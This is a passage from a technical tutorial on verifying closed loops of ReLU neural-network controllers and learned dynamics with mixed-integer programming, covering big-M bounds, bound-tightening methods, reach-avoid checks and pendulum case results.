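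The proof relies on the exactness of the encoding for a single network, which holds when the big-M constants are valid.

Suppose first that some initial state reaches the target set after T steps. We run the two networks from that state for T steps and record every neuron's output, every action and every state. We set each binary variable to 1 if its neuron's pre-activation was positive and to 0 otherwise. These values satisfy the constraints for every neuron, and they satisfy the linking constraints because each recorded output was the next recorded input. The last state is in the target set, so the program has a solution.

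Suppose the program has a solution. Its x₀ lies in the initial set. The first copy of the controller's constraints forces u₀ = π(x₀), and the first copy of the plant's constraints forces x₁ = f(x₀, u₀), so x₁ is the state the model reaches after one step. By the same reasoning, x₂ is the state after two steps, and so on up to x_T, which the final constraints place in the target set.

The half of the proof showing that every solution is a trajectory of the two networks holds even when a constant is too small, because the inequalities still force y = p when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. The other half, showing that every trajectory gives a solution, needs valid constants, since otherwise the recorded trajectory might violate a constraint and be excluded.

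The theorem concerns whether the state is in the target set after exactly T steps, so a trajectory that enters the set at step 3 and leaves at step 4 doesn't count for T = 5. A requirement on every step up to a deadline needs constraints on the intermediate states, which are already variables in the program.

To check for particular actions, Akintunde and colleagues add one more copy of the controller after the last copy of the plant and place the target constraints on its output. The program then has a solution if and only if some initial state leads the controller to choose one of the target actions after T steps. This could show, for example, whether a controller can request full torque at that step.

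### Residual dynamics

Many models predict the change in the state instead of the new state, so that

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + F(xₜ, uₜ).

If F is a ReLU network, the modeller adds xₜ to the linear equation for the next state, which requires no extra binary variables. Without this direct connection, a network would have to carry the state through its hidden layers, for example by using x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which takes two ReLUs per state variable in every hidden layer.

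Akinwande and colleagues use the residual form xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + Buₜ + εₜ)δ, where δ is the length of a time step, εₜ is the disturbance and the fixed matrix B converts the action uₜ into a rate of change. Only F needs a piecewise-linear encoding, because the rest of the equation is linear.

A similar adjustment corrects a common flaw in learned models, which is that a trained network will rarely predict that a perfectly balanced pendulum stays exactly where it is. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) define the next state as φ(x, u) − φ(x\*, u\*) + x\*, where φ is the trained network, x\* is the goal state and u\* is the action that should hold the plant there. At x\* and u\*, the first two terms cancel and the prediction is exactly x\*. The correction is a constant, so it doesn't increase the size of the program.

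### Clipped actions

The earlier formula for the pendulum's torque limit, ReLU(u + 2) − ReLU(u − 2) − 2, takes two binary variables per step. Dai and colleagues nest one ReLU inside another instead. For the pendulum, their formula becomes

2 − ReLU(4 − ReLU(u + 2)).

For a request of 5, the inner ReLU outputs 7 and the outer ReLU outputs 0, so the result is 2. For a request of −3, the inner ReLU outputs 0 and the outer ReLU outputs 4, so the result is −2.

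Both formulas are exact and each needs two binary variables, but their relaxations differ. In the earlier example, where the request is zero and its allowed range is −5 to 5, the side-by-side version allows clipped torques from −1.5 to 1.5, while the nested version allows −0.86 to 1.5. No convex relaxation can improve on the nested version's lower limit, so in this case nesting gives a tighter program of the same size.

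In planning, the constraint −2 ≤ uₜ ≤ 2 can replace the clipping, since the solver chooses the action and the constraint only limits the choice. This avoids the binary variables that clipping needs. In verification, the controller network determines the requested action, so the constraint would exclude every trajectory in which the request exceeds what the motor can deliver, and those may well be the dangerous ones. Similarly, if the real system clips the pendulum's velocity at ±8, the program must clip it too.

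### Known physics

When the plant's dynamics are known and linear, they can be encoded without a network. Sosnin and Tsay use plants of the form xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ with fixed matrices A and B. These equations go directly into the program, and only the controller's ReLUs need binary variables.

Knowing part of the dynamics helps in the same way. To make training easier, Akintunde and colleagues used networks only for the sine and cosine in their pendulum model, instead of training one network to imitate the whole pendulum. The linear parts of the model are therefore exact, and each network has a single input.

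Sidrane and colleagues avoid training. They introduce a variable v for the sine and require it to lie between two piecewise-linear functions, one never above the sine and one never below it. To handle a product x × y, they shift and scale the variables to make them positive, rewrite the product as exp(log x + log y), and bound the exponential and the logarithms in the same way. The constraints allow a range of next states instead of one, so a solution may not be a real trajectory. But every real trajectory satisfies the constraints, so if the program has no solution, the original equations have no bad trajectory.

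Some plants follow different linear rules, called modes, in different conditions. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) give each mode a binary variable and require these variables to sum to 1. The variable equal to 1 selects the active mode. A plant with five modes therefore adds five binary variables per step to those of the controller.

Binary variables can represent discontinuous dynamics exactly, which a ReLU network cannot, as an example from Akintunde and colleagues shows. A 1 kg cart moves on a frictionless track of length 10. If the cart has position p and velocity w, and the controller pushes it with force a for one second, its new position is p + w + a/2 and its new velocity is w + a. If the new position would be beyond either end of the track, the cart stops at that end and its velocity drops to zero. A ReLU network is continuous,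 so it can only approximate this drop, whereas a mixed-integer program can switch between the rules with a binary variable. However, mixed-integer programs cannot express strict inequalities such as "greater than 10", so when the new position is exactly 10, the program has to allow both velocities, w + a and zero.

### How large the program is

Every ReLU needs a binary variable at every step, so the unrolled program has at most

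T × (controller ReLUs + dynamics ReLUs)

binary variables, plus two per step for each clipped action. Stable neurons reduce the total. The formula counts evaluations of a network, not networks. If a model of a two-jointed arm uses the same sine network for both joints, that network's ReLUs count twice in every step.

In planning, the controller's term disappears. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) plan over a ReLU dynamics network in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* and find that the complexity of their program grows linearly with the number of neurons, the horizon and the numbers of state and control variables. Other exact methods need as many binary quantities. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) describes the graph of a network with n ReLUs as a geometric set with 4n continuous generators, n binary generators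 and 3n constraints.

The pendulum program of Akintunde and colleagues has about 1,214 constraints, 727 continuous variables and 246 binary variables per step. Their one-step program has 729 continuous variables, two more than the per-step count, which matches the angle and velocity of the additional state. At four inequalities per binary variable, ReLUs would account for 984 of the constraints per step, leaving 230 for linear equations and limits. Their longest horizon was eight steps, or about 9,700 constraints and 1,968 binary variables.

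Using smaller networks can save more binary variables than shortening the horizon. Dai and colleagues' pendulum controller has two hidden layers of two neurons, and their dynamics network has two hidden layers of five, for a total of 14 neurons. These are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, but each still needs one binary variable. Ten steps would take 140 binary variables for the two networks and 20 for clipping the torque, fewer than the other pendulum program uses for a single step. Smaller networks can be less accurate, however. For a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, Dai and colleagues used a dynamics network with only 20 hidden neurons and accepted a noticeably larger prediction error, because a more accurate network would have been too large for their solver.

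## Computing bounds before the solver starts

Each ReLU in the unrolled program needs a lower limit L and an upper limit U on its pre-activation at every time step. The program is wrong if these limits are too narrow and slow to solve if they are too wide. The modeller computes them from the set of possible starting states and the weights of the networks. Depending on the method, this takes anywhere from a few multiplications per neuron to solving two integer programs per neuron.

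### Interval propagation

Interval propagation works forwards one layer at a time and treats every input to a layer as independent. To find the largest possible pre-activation, it pairs each positive weight with the upper limit of its input and each negative weight with the lower limit:

U = b + Σ⁺ wᵢ · (upper limit of hᵢ) + Σ⁻ wᵢ · (lower limit of hᵢ),

where Σ⁺ runs over the positive weights and Σ⁻ over the negative ones. Exchanging the upper and lower limits gives L. Applying the ReLU to L and U gives the range of the neuron's output, which is an input range for the next layer. In a closed loop, the calculation continues from the controller to the dynamics network and from each predicted state to the next time step.

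In the two-step example from the previous section, the controller is u = −ReLU(x), the dynamics network is x⁺ = 2·ReLU(x + u + 0.5) − 0.5, and x₀ lies between −1 and 1, so u₀ lies between −1 and 0. Interval propagation treats x₀ and u₀ as independent and adds their limits, which gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the dynamics neuron's pre-activation and −0.5 to 2.5 for the next state. The upper limit on the state rises to 5.5 after two steps and 11.5 after three, although the true limit is 0.5 after every step.

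The upper limit of 2.5 comes from combining x₀ = 1 with u₀ = 0, a pair that the exact program rules out. Because the interval calculation always allows an action of zero, its upper limits of 1, 2.5, 5.5 and 11.5 are the states the plant would pass through from x₀ = 1 with no controller. After t steps the limit is 1.5 × 2ᵗ − 0.5, which exceeds 1,500 at ten steps.

Larger systems behave the same way. Sosnin and Tsay plotted the bounds for a four-layer controller over three time steps. The exact bounds on the state shrank from step to step, as they should when a controller steers a system towards its set point. The bounds from every other method grew exponentially, and those from interval propagation grew fastest.

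Intervals are still in use, partly because they work better on small sets of states. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) computes them separately for each cell of the input space. Suppose x₀ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 in the example. The controller's neuron is then always on, the action lies between −0.4 and −0.2, and the interval for the dynamics neuron's pre-activation is 0.3 to 0.7. This interval is far from tight, since the true value is always 0.5, but it is positive, so both neurons are stable and the first step needs no binary variables. The drawback is the number of cells, since ten per dimension makes 10,000 for a system with four state variables.

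### Linear bound propagation

Linear bounds keep some of the information that intervals lose. They limit each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of its inputs instead of by two numbers. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. In the example, the controller neuron's output y₀ is at most (x₀ + 1)/2 and at least αx₀, for any slope α from 0 to 1, so the dynamics neuron's pre-activation, x₀ − y₀ + 0.5, is at most (1 − α)x₀ + 0.5. With α = 0 this gives an upper limit of 1.5, no better than intervals, and with α = 1 it gives the exact limit of 0.5. CROWN chooses each slope by a simple rule, while a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent.

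CROWN and α-CROWN can leave far fewer neurons unstable than interval bounds do. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on 85 verification problems for digit classifiers with an average of 756 ReLUs. On average, interval bounds left 634 neurons unstable, CROWN left 302 and α-CROWN left 269.

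### Tightening with linear programs

Optimisation-based bound tightening computes a neuron's upper bound U by maximising its pre-activation over the initial set and the constraints for all earlier layers and time steps. Minimising the same quantity gives the lower bound L. If the binary variables may take fractional values, both problems are linear programs. The resulting bounds are valid because this relaxation contains every true trajectory.

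In the example, the controller neuron's limits at step 0 are −1 and 1, so the relaxation requires y₀ ≥ 0, y₀ ≥ x₀ and y₀ ≤ (x₀ + 1)/2. The dynamics neuron's pre-activation is x₀ − y₀ + 0.5. It is at most 0.5 because y₀ ≥ x₀, and at least x₀/2 because y₀ ≤ (x₀ + 1)/2. Since x₀ ≥ −1, its lower limit is −0.5. With limits of ±0.5 on this neuron, the next linear programs give −0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5. At step 1 the controller neuron therefore satisfies y₁ ≤ (x₁ + 0.5)/2, and by the same reasoning the dynamics neuron's pre-activation is between 0 and 0.5.

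| Quantity | Interval propagation | Linear programs (exact here) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller pre-activation, step 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Dynamics pre-activation, step 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| State x₁, also the controller pre-activation at step 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Dynamics pre-activation, step 1 | −2.5 to 3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| State x₂ | −0.5 to 5.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The dynamics neuron at step 1 is therefore always on, and three of the four binary variables remain.

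The linear programs have to run layer by layer, adding each layer's new limits to the constraints before the next layer starts. If the modeller had kept the interval limits of ±1.5 for the first dynamics neuron while bounding x₁, the relaxation would have allowed x₁ to reach 1.5 instead of 0.5. The linear programs for neurons in the same layer can run in parallel.

The example is unusually easy for this method because each network has a single neuron with a single input. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing such a neuron's graph, so any linear function has the same maximum over the triangle as over the graph itself. Errors appear when several relaxed neurons combine. For the pendulum's torque limit, ReLU(u + 2) − ReLU(u − 2) − 2, with the requested torque u between −5 and 5, interval propagation gives a range of −5 to 5 and the linear programs give −2.9 to 2.9. The true range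 is −2 to 2. Here the modeller already knows the true range and can add it as a constraint.

The method requires two linear programs for each neuron at every time step. The eight-step pendulum program of Akintunde and colleagues has 1,968 binary variables, so it would need 3,936 linear programs. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* notes that the method scales badly to large, deep networks. It can still be worthwhile, since Plate and colleagues measured faster solve times with it on their 1,080 networks.

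Linear bound propagation cannot give tighter bounds than these linear programs. According to Sosnin and Tsay, α-CROWN matches them when its gradient descent fully converges. The partition relaxation, which splits a neuron's inputs into groups, gives tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation and still uses only linear programs. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that any tighter method must take the binary variables into account therefore holds for the triangle relaxation but not in general. In one of Sosnin and Tsay's tests on a single network, the average width of the output range was 33.4 with the triangle relaxation and 26.5 with the partition relaxation using four groups, compared with an exact width of 22.8.

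### Tightening with integer programs

Keeping the binary variables integer in the same problems gives the tightest possible L and U. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) note in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* that finding these bounds is NP-hard. In an unrolled program, the bound problems for the last time step contain almost all the constraints of the full program, so they can be nearly as hard to solve.

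The modeller can limit the solver's running time and still get valid constants by using the proven bound instead of the incumbent. Suppose that the solver is maximising a pre-activation and stops early with an incumbent of 0.3 and a proven upper bound of 0.8. U must then be 0.8, because some trajectory may reach a value above 0.3. The solver can also stop as soon as it has determined the pre-activation's sign. If it proves while maximising that the pre-activation cannot exceed zero, the neuron is always off and its exact limits no longer matter.

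Whether exact bounds are worth the time depends on the network. Badilla and colleagues trained 96 digit classifiers and found that bounds from linear programs were usually close to the exact ones. The worst was twice the exact value, in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons. The relative error grew exponentially from layer to layer. They also used the bounds to search for small changes to an image that would alter its classification. Crude bounds, computed from a single number per layer, worked about as well as the others on shallow networks, while exact bounds gave the best results on the deepest. They generally recommend linear programs, and suggest a hybrid that uses crude bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and integer programs at the end.

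Grimstad and Andersson found a similar pattern when they counted bounding time as well as solving time. Their test problems each contained two networks that approximated quadratic functions, and they allowed 600 seconds in total. With up to 60 hidden neurons per network, interval bounds gave the shortest total time. With 160, the solver solved two of five problems using interval bounds, three using bounds from linear programs, and all five using bounds from integer programs limited to one second each. With the integer programs, computing the bounds took an average of 196 seconds and solving the problem took 78.

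### Rolling windows

A compromise is to keep the binary variables but leave out distant layers. To bound the neurons in layer t, a rolling-horizon method includes only a window of the last few layers before it and replaces everything earlier with the bounds already computed for the window's first layer. It then moves the window forward by one layer. A longer window gives tighter bounds because it preserves more of the dependencies between neurons, but it makes each integer program larger.

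Zhao and colleagues tested windows of two to five layers, depending on the depth of the network, and limited each integer program to 30 seconds. They then solved the verification problems with Gurobi, limiting each to 20 minutes in total.

| Source of L and U | Unstable neurons | Bounding time | Total time | Verified, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 4 s | 712 s | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 4 s | 349 s | 62 |
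| α-CROWN | 269 | 5 s | 346 s | 61 |
| Integer programs over all earlier layers | 102 | 121 s | 202 s | 79 |
| Integer programs over a window | 102 | 90 s | 155 s | 80 |

The windowed limits were slightly tighter on average than those from the full integer programs, probably because more of the smaller programs finished within 30 seconds. This would be impossible if every program ran to completion. The integer programs ran on 512 processor threads, so the bounding times depend on having a lot of hardware. On one difficult problem, a window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, whereas a window of three stabilised almost as many as the full method.

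In a closed loop, the window's starting point matters as well as its length. In the two-step example, a window that starts from a range for xₜ and covers one whole time step recovers the exact limits. A window that starts after the controller has separate ranges for xₜ and uₜ and gives the same result as interval propagation.

### A comparison over four time steps

The most direct evidence on closed loops comes from Sosnin and Tsay. Their linear plant has four state variables and two control inputs. Besides the 100 controllers with six layers of 10 neurons, they trained another 100 with a single layer of 60 neurons. Each controller learned from 30,000 decisions of a conventional optimising controller. The task was to find how far the state could move in a randomly chosen direction after four steps (K = 4 in their notation), starting from anywhere in a given set. Gurobi had an hour for each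 problem. For the six-layer controllers, the averages were:

| Source of L and U | Relaxation gap | Bounding time | Solve time | Solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.35 s | 933 s | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| One layer at a time | 66,960% | 1.65 s | 809 s | 76 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 5,016% | 9 s | 423 s | 86 |
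| Linear programs, two groups | 4,168% | 38 s | 345 s | 86 |
| Linear programs, four groups | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Integer programs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

With exact bounds, solving the final problem took less than six seconds, but computing the bounds took almost 19 minutes. Interval bounds took almost no time to compute but left 24 problems unsolved after an hour. Linear programs with four groups had the lowest combined time for computing bounds and solving, at 357 seconds.

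The average solve times understate the benefit of tight bounds because they cover only problems that every method solved. CROWN solved 73 of the 100 problems, so the averages exclude at least 27, including all 24 on which intervals ran out of time. On the remaining, easier problems, intervals are faster, with a combined time of 996 seconds against 1,132 for integer programs, but they do not give an answer for all 100 controllers.

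Exact bounds are also more useful when the modeller measures the state in several directions. L and U do not depend on the direction, so the same values can be reused for each one. On these averages, integer programs outperform the four-group linear programs when there are four or more directions. Exact tightening also gives the smallest box that contains every reachable state, which may be enough to prove safety without solving anything further.

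The layer-by-layer method did surprisingly poorly over four time steps, where its relaxation gap was 13 times that of the big-M linear programs. When Sosnin and Tsay bounded the output of a single six-layer network, the two methods were equally tight, with an average width of 33.1. The multi-step gap is probably larger for the same reason as in the two-step example: the next state depends on the current state and the action together, and a one-layer window does not contain the link between them.

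For the controllers with one layer of 60 neurons, all eight methods solved all 100 problems. Average solve times ranged from 7.8 seconds with bounds from integer programs to 76 seconds with CROWN bounds, and interval bounds took 63 seconds. Computing the exact bounds took 431 seconds, so for a single direction the plain big-M linear programs were the better choice, at 47 seconds in total. Both kinds of controller give a four-step program with at most 240 binary variables, but the unrolled program has four hidden layers for the one-layer controllers and 24 for the deeper ones. With interval bounds, the relaxation gap was about 150 times larger for the deeper program.

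Tighter bounds help less when something else makes the problem hard. Sosnin and Tsay also computed the largest difference between each network's action and the action of the optimising controller it was trained to imitate. This problem covers a single decision, and much of its difficulty comes from encoding the optimising controller. For the six-layer networks, replacing interval bounds with exact ones raised the number of problems solved only from 67 to 73.

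### What a neural plant adds

Unlike Sosnin and Tsay's linear plant, a dynamics network adds binary variables and relaxation error at every step. One with two hidden layers would turn their 24-layer program into a 32-layer one. Exact tightening would need two further integer programs per time step for each neuron in the dynamics network, and every problem for a later step would include that network's binary variables from earlier steps. The results for a linear plant therefore probably understate how much computation exact bounds would take with a dynamics network and how quickly the looser methods would deteriorate.

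In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) studied a simulated lunar lander, replacing its motion with a piecewise-linear approximation. The approximation needs binary variables, as a dynamics network would, but it is not a trained network, so the study is only partial evidence about encodings that include one. The controller was a recurrent network, which carries memory between steps, with two layers of 32 neurons. They asked whether the lander's angle would stay below a threshold after a given number of steps. Before solving the integer program, they propagated bounds through time and removed the binary variable of every ReLU whose input had a fixed sign within those bounds.

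For one and two steps, the bounds alone were enough to settle the question in about a tenth of a second. For ten steps, removing the stable neurons cut the solve time from 1,392 to 396 seconds for the smallest of three thresholds, from 2,241 to 553 for the middle one and from 1,784 to 453 for the largest. Even bounds that take little compute made the ten-step program about four times faster to solve. Hosseini and colleagues did not try optimisation-based tightening.

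*Efficient model predictive control for nonlinear systems modelled by deep neural networks* (Lan, 2024) uses a trained ReLU network for part of a pendulum's dynamics, but computes all the constants with intervals. Lan expects tighter methods to stabilise more neurons and leaves them to future work. Wu and colleagues used time-limited integer programs to tighten the ranges of states and actions for learned plants. None of these studies compares the main tightening methods on a loop of two trained networks, so their ranking in that setting is extrapolated from linear plants and single networks.

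### When the same state limits hold at every step

Assuming a fixed range for the state at every step limits how much the bounds grow with the horizon, because the modeller can compute one set of constants for a single step and use it throughout the program. This assumption is safe in planning but often wrong in verification.

In planning, the limits on states and actions are constraints. Lan requires the pendulum's angle to stay within ±π/2, its velocity within ±5 and the torque within ±3 at every predicted step. Plans that violate these limits are inadmissible anyway, so the constants L and U can safely exclude them. Lan computes L and U once from the limits and uses them at every step, so they do not grow with the horizon. Say and colleagues similarly derive a bound on the reward for one step, over all permitted states and actions, and add it to the program at every step. If the planner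 only penalises states outside the limits, a plan may leave them, and the constants are then no longer valid.

The plant's current state can narrow the ranges further. Wu and colleagues include it in their tightening problems, so their bounds cover the states reachable from that point instead of the full permitted range. These bounds hold only for that starting state, while Lan's constants remain valid whenever the controller replans, as long as the networks and limits stay the same.

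Constraints on later states can also tighten the bounds on earlier neurons, though usually not by much. Grimstad and Andersson show that if 100 inputs contribute equally to a neuron, its range must shrink by 99% before interval arithmetic tightens the range of any input. In their experiments, output limits tightened the bounds much only when the bounds were computed with integer programs that included the later layers. On random networks, forcing the output to be exactly zero reduced the average width of the ranges by 24%. The effect was much greater in an oil-production problem with ten embedded networks, where the pressure at the end of each main pipeline was fixed. For the deeper versions of these networks, Gurobi found no feasible solution within an hour when the bounds came from interval arithmetic, linear programs or integer programs that ignored the output limits. With exact bounds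 that accounted for the output limits, it found the optimum in five seconds, but computing those bounds took 10,161 seconds.

Verification checks whether the controller keeps the state within its limits, so assuming that it does can hide a failure. Suppose the controller in the two-step example fails and always outputs zero, and we want to know whether the state can reach 3 or more after two steps. It can, because from x₀ = 1 the state goes to 2.5 and then to 5.5. But if the modeller computes the constants assuming that x₁ is at most 1, then x₂ can be at most 2.5. The program has no solution, and the solver wrongly reports that the state cannot reach 3.

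The modeller may use a limit at any step where an earlier calculation has proved that it holds. If the check for step 1 proves that every reachable state lies within ±1, the program for step 2 can use that range for x₁. A physical stop can also justify a limit. The simulated pendulum clips its velocity at ±8, so that range holds at every step if the program includes the clipping. The range of states observed in simulations is not a valid limit, because an unsimulated trajectory may leave it.

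When searching for the first violation, the modeller can compute bounds from the safe range without first proving that trajectories stay inside it. If a trajectory leaves the range, it does so for the first time at some step k, and all its earlier states are safe. The modeller therefore solves one program for each k up to the horizon, requiring x₀ to xₖ₋₁ to be safe and xₖ to be unsafe. All the networks in these programs take safe states as input, so constants computed from the safe range are valid for every neuron. Only xₖ must be allowed to leave the range. If no program has a solution, no trajectory leaves the safe range within the horizon.

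The strongest justification is a range that the system cannot leave. Hosseini and colleagues call a set an inductive invariant if it contains all the initial states and every step from a state in the set ends in the set. In the two-step example with its working controller, the linear programs show that every state between −1 and 1 moves to a state between −0.5 and 0.5. The range from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant, so limits computed for one step hold at every later step. Interval propagation cannot establish this, because its limit after one step is 2.5. Finding an invariant for a realistic system can take a long time. When Hosseini and colleagues searched for invariants to verify a 32-neuron cart-pole controller, two of their four runs reached the 10,000-second limit without an answer.

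## Checking that a closed loop reaches its goal and avoids danger

A reach-avoid property requires every trajectory from the initial set to enter a goal set by a deadline T, and to stay out of an unsafe set until it gets there. The solver searches for a single set of values that satisfies the constraints, so it cannot test every trajectory directly. The modeller therefore encodes the negation of the property, and the solver searches for one trajectory that violates the property.

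### Two ways to violate the property

If the goal and the unsafe set do not overlap, a trajectory can violate the requirement in two ways. It can enter the unsafe set at some step k without having reached the goal earlier, or it can stay outside the goal from step 0 to step T.

The small closed loop from the earlier sections has controller u = −ReLU(x) and dynamics network x⁺ = 2·ReLU(x + u + 0.5) − 0.5. It moves a state x between −0.5 and 0 to 2x + 0.5, and any positive state to 0.5. In this example, x₀ lies between −0.4 and −0.2, the goal is the range from −0.15 to 0.35, and the deadline is step 2.

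| x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 (in the goal) |
| −0.3 | −0.1 (in the goal) | 0.3 (in the goal) |
| −0.2 | 0.1 (in the goal) | 0.5 |

Trajectories that start at −0.325 or above are in the goal at step 1, and the rest are there at step 2, so the loop meets its deadline.

Now suppose that all states of 0.45 or more are unsafe. The trajectory from −0.2 enters the unsafe set at step 2, but it has already reached the goal, so the property still holds. Akinwande and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires trajectories to avoid the unsafe set at every step up to T, and this loop fails it. The looser definition suits a task that ends at the goal, such as docking, but a vehicle that keeps moving needs the stricter one. They also let the unsafe set change from step to step, which could represent a moving obstacle.

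### Inside and outside a polytope

A polytope is a region with flat faces, described by a list of linear inequalities cᵢ·x ≤ dᵢ, one for each face. If the unsafe set is a polytope, the modeller can require a state to lie inside it by adding its inequalities to the program, with no extra binary variables. If there are several unsafe polytopes, such as separate obstacles, each can have its own program.

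Placing a state outside the goal is harder, because a state is outside if it breaks any one of the goal's inequalities. The modeller gives each face a binary variable zᵢ and requires

cᵢ·x ≥ dᵢ + ε − Mᵢ(1 − zᵢ) for every face i, and Σ zᵢ ≥ 1.

When zᵢ = 1, the state must lie beyond face i by a margin ε. When zᵢ = 0, the constant Mᵢ switches the constraint off, as long as Mᵢ is at least dᵢ + ε minus the smallest value that cᵢ·x can take. The sum forces the state beyond at least one face. In the example, with states between −1 and 1 and no margin, the constraints at each step are

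x ≤ −0.15 + 1.15(1 − z₁), x ≥ 0.35 − 1.35(1 − z₂), z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1.

A goal with upper and lower bounds on the pendulum's angle and velocity has four faces, so it adds only four binary variables per step to the 246 the networks need.

The margin is there because "outside" means cᵢ·x > dᵢ, and mixed-integer programs cannot express strict inequalities. A positive margin ε excludes trajectories that miss the goal by less than ε, so finding no violation proves only that every trajectory enters a slightly enlarged goal. With ε set to zero, the goal's boundary counts as outside. Finding no violation is then a valid proof that every trajectory reaches the goal, but a reported violation may be a trajectory that only touches the boundary. A proof therefore requires either no margin or a goal that is first shrunk by ε. A positive margin is useful for finding clear violations, and it should exceed the solver's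 numerical tolerance, which is one millionth by default in Gurobi.

Some properties need no margin because their negation is a non-strict inequality. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) call two aircraft safely separated if their heights differ by more than 100 feet, so the negation is a difference of at most 100 feet.

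### One program or a separate one for each step

To search for an unsafe state, the modeller solves one program for each k up to T, as in the earlier search for a first violation, but here x₀ to xₖ₋₁ must be outside the goal and xₖ must be unsafe. The early programs are small, and solving them all in order of increasing k finds the shortest violation first. The programs can also run in parallel.

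The search for a trajectory that misses the goal cannot be split into separate checks for each step in this way, because the same trajectory has to be outside the goal at every step. In the example, separate checks at steps 0, 1 and 2 would each find a state outside the goal. Every starting state is outside at step 0, the trajectory from −0.4 is outside at step 1, and the trajectory from −0.2 is outside at step 2. But no single trajectory is outside at all three steps, so a program that combines the three conditions has no solution.

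Akinwande and colleagues use a simpler test, which checks whether all trajectories are in the goal at the same step. Passing this test proves that every trajectory reaches the goal, but a system can fail it even when every trajectory arrives on time, as the example does for the deadline of 2.

A single program can also cover both kinds of violation. Let vₖ be a binary variable that equals 1 if the trajectory enters the unsafe set at step k, and let w equal 1 if it misses the goal throughout. The program requires

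v₀ + v₁ + … + v_T + w = 1.

It enforces the unsafe set's inequalities at step k only when vₖ = 1, by means of another large constant. At each step t, it replaces the condition Σ zᵢ ≥ 1 with

Σ zᵢ ≥ w + vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T,

so the state has to be outside the goal only at the steps where the chosen violation requires it. This needs one run of the solver instead of T + 2, and avoids solving the early steps repeatedly. However, the relaxation can set each vₖ to a small fraction, which switches off most of the unsafe set's constraints at once, so branch and bound may have to try the steps one by one anyway.

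### What each answer establishes

If the program is feasible, the modeller can confirm the violation by running both networks from the starting state in the solution. The modeller can then run a simulator or the real plant from the same state to check whether the violation occurs there too or comes from an error in the dynamics network.

If the program is infeasible and the big-M constants are valid, the two networks satisfy the property up to step T but may violate it afterward. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that exact programs require so much computation that researchers often use convex relaxations instead, which are inconclusive when they fail to prove a property.

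Simulating first makes sense because a counterexample found by simulation is just as conclusive as one found by verification and takes much less computation. Akinwande and colleagues sampled starting states for 12 reach-avoid problems from a verification competition, as a check on their finding that four of the specifications do not hold.

### Bounding the reachable set

The modeller can also replace the yes-or-no question with an objective. Maximising c·xₖ over the unrolled program gives the furthest the state can get in direction c after k steps. In the example, maximising and minimising x₂ gives 0.5 and −0.1, so every trajectory lies in that range at step 2.

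To prove that c·xₖ never exceeds a limit d, Hosseini and colleagues maximise c·xₖ and compare the result with d. The difference is the safety margin, which a feasibility check does not give. If we only need to know whether the limit holds, the solver can stop once its upper bound is at most d.

To test exactly whether all trajectories are in a polytope-shaped goal at step k, the modeller maximises cᵢ·xₖ for each face's inequality cᵢ·x ≤ dᵢ. All trajectories are in the goal if and only if no maximum exceeds its dᵢ. This test needs no binary variables to represent being outside the goal.

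For an unsafe set, the same approach can be inconclusive. Each direction gives a flat boundary that no trajectory crosses, and together these boundaries enclose the reachable set in a convex region. The reachable set may be nonconvex because the networks are piecewise linear. If it curves around an obstacle, the convex region can overlap the obstacle no matter how many directions are used. Requiring the state to be inside the obstacle and checking feasibility gives the exact answer.

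The directions commonly used are two per state variable, one for each sign, which give a box. Akinwande and colleagues compute such boxes step by step, starting each step from the previous box. This keeps each problem short but loses the relations between variables and between steps, so they switch to a tighter calculation when the boxes are too large to prove the property. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) also verifies reach-avoid properties by computing reachable sets forwards in time. It uses mixed-integer programs for the controller and for piecewise-linear bounds on the plant.

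### What the pendulum tests found

Akintunde and colleagues first tested their pendulum controller over one time step. The pendulum started out leaning left and moving left, with a velocity between −0.18 and −0.10. They checked whether the velocity could be −0.20 or lower after the controller acted.

From an angle of −0.049 and a velocity of −0.165, the pendulum needed a push to the right, but the controller pushed it slightly to the left with a torque of −0.018, and the velocity became −0.200. Akintunde and colleagues then ran the mirror-image test on the right-hand side, and the program was infeasible.

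The pendulum's equations are the same in both directions, so a good controller should treat the two sides alike. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from biased training data or from the training algorithm, and that such counterexamples could serve as extra training data. The violation is very slight, because the final velocity only just reaches the threshold. A feasibility check can return any violation, so this may not be the worst one, which minimising the final velocity would have found.

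The published figures are also inconsistent. The stated starting angles run from −π/8 to −π/16, or about −0.393 to −0.196, which excludes −0.049. That angle equals −π/64, so the range is probably a misprint. The comparison between the two sides depends on both tests having used mirror-image ranges.

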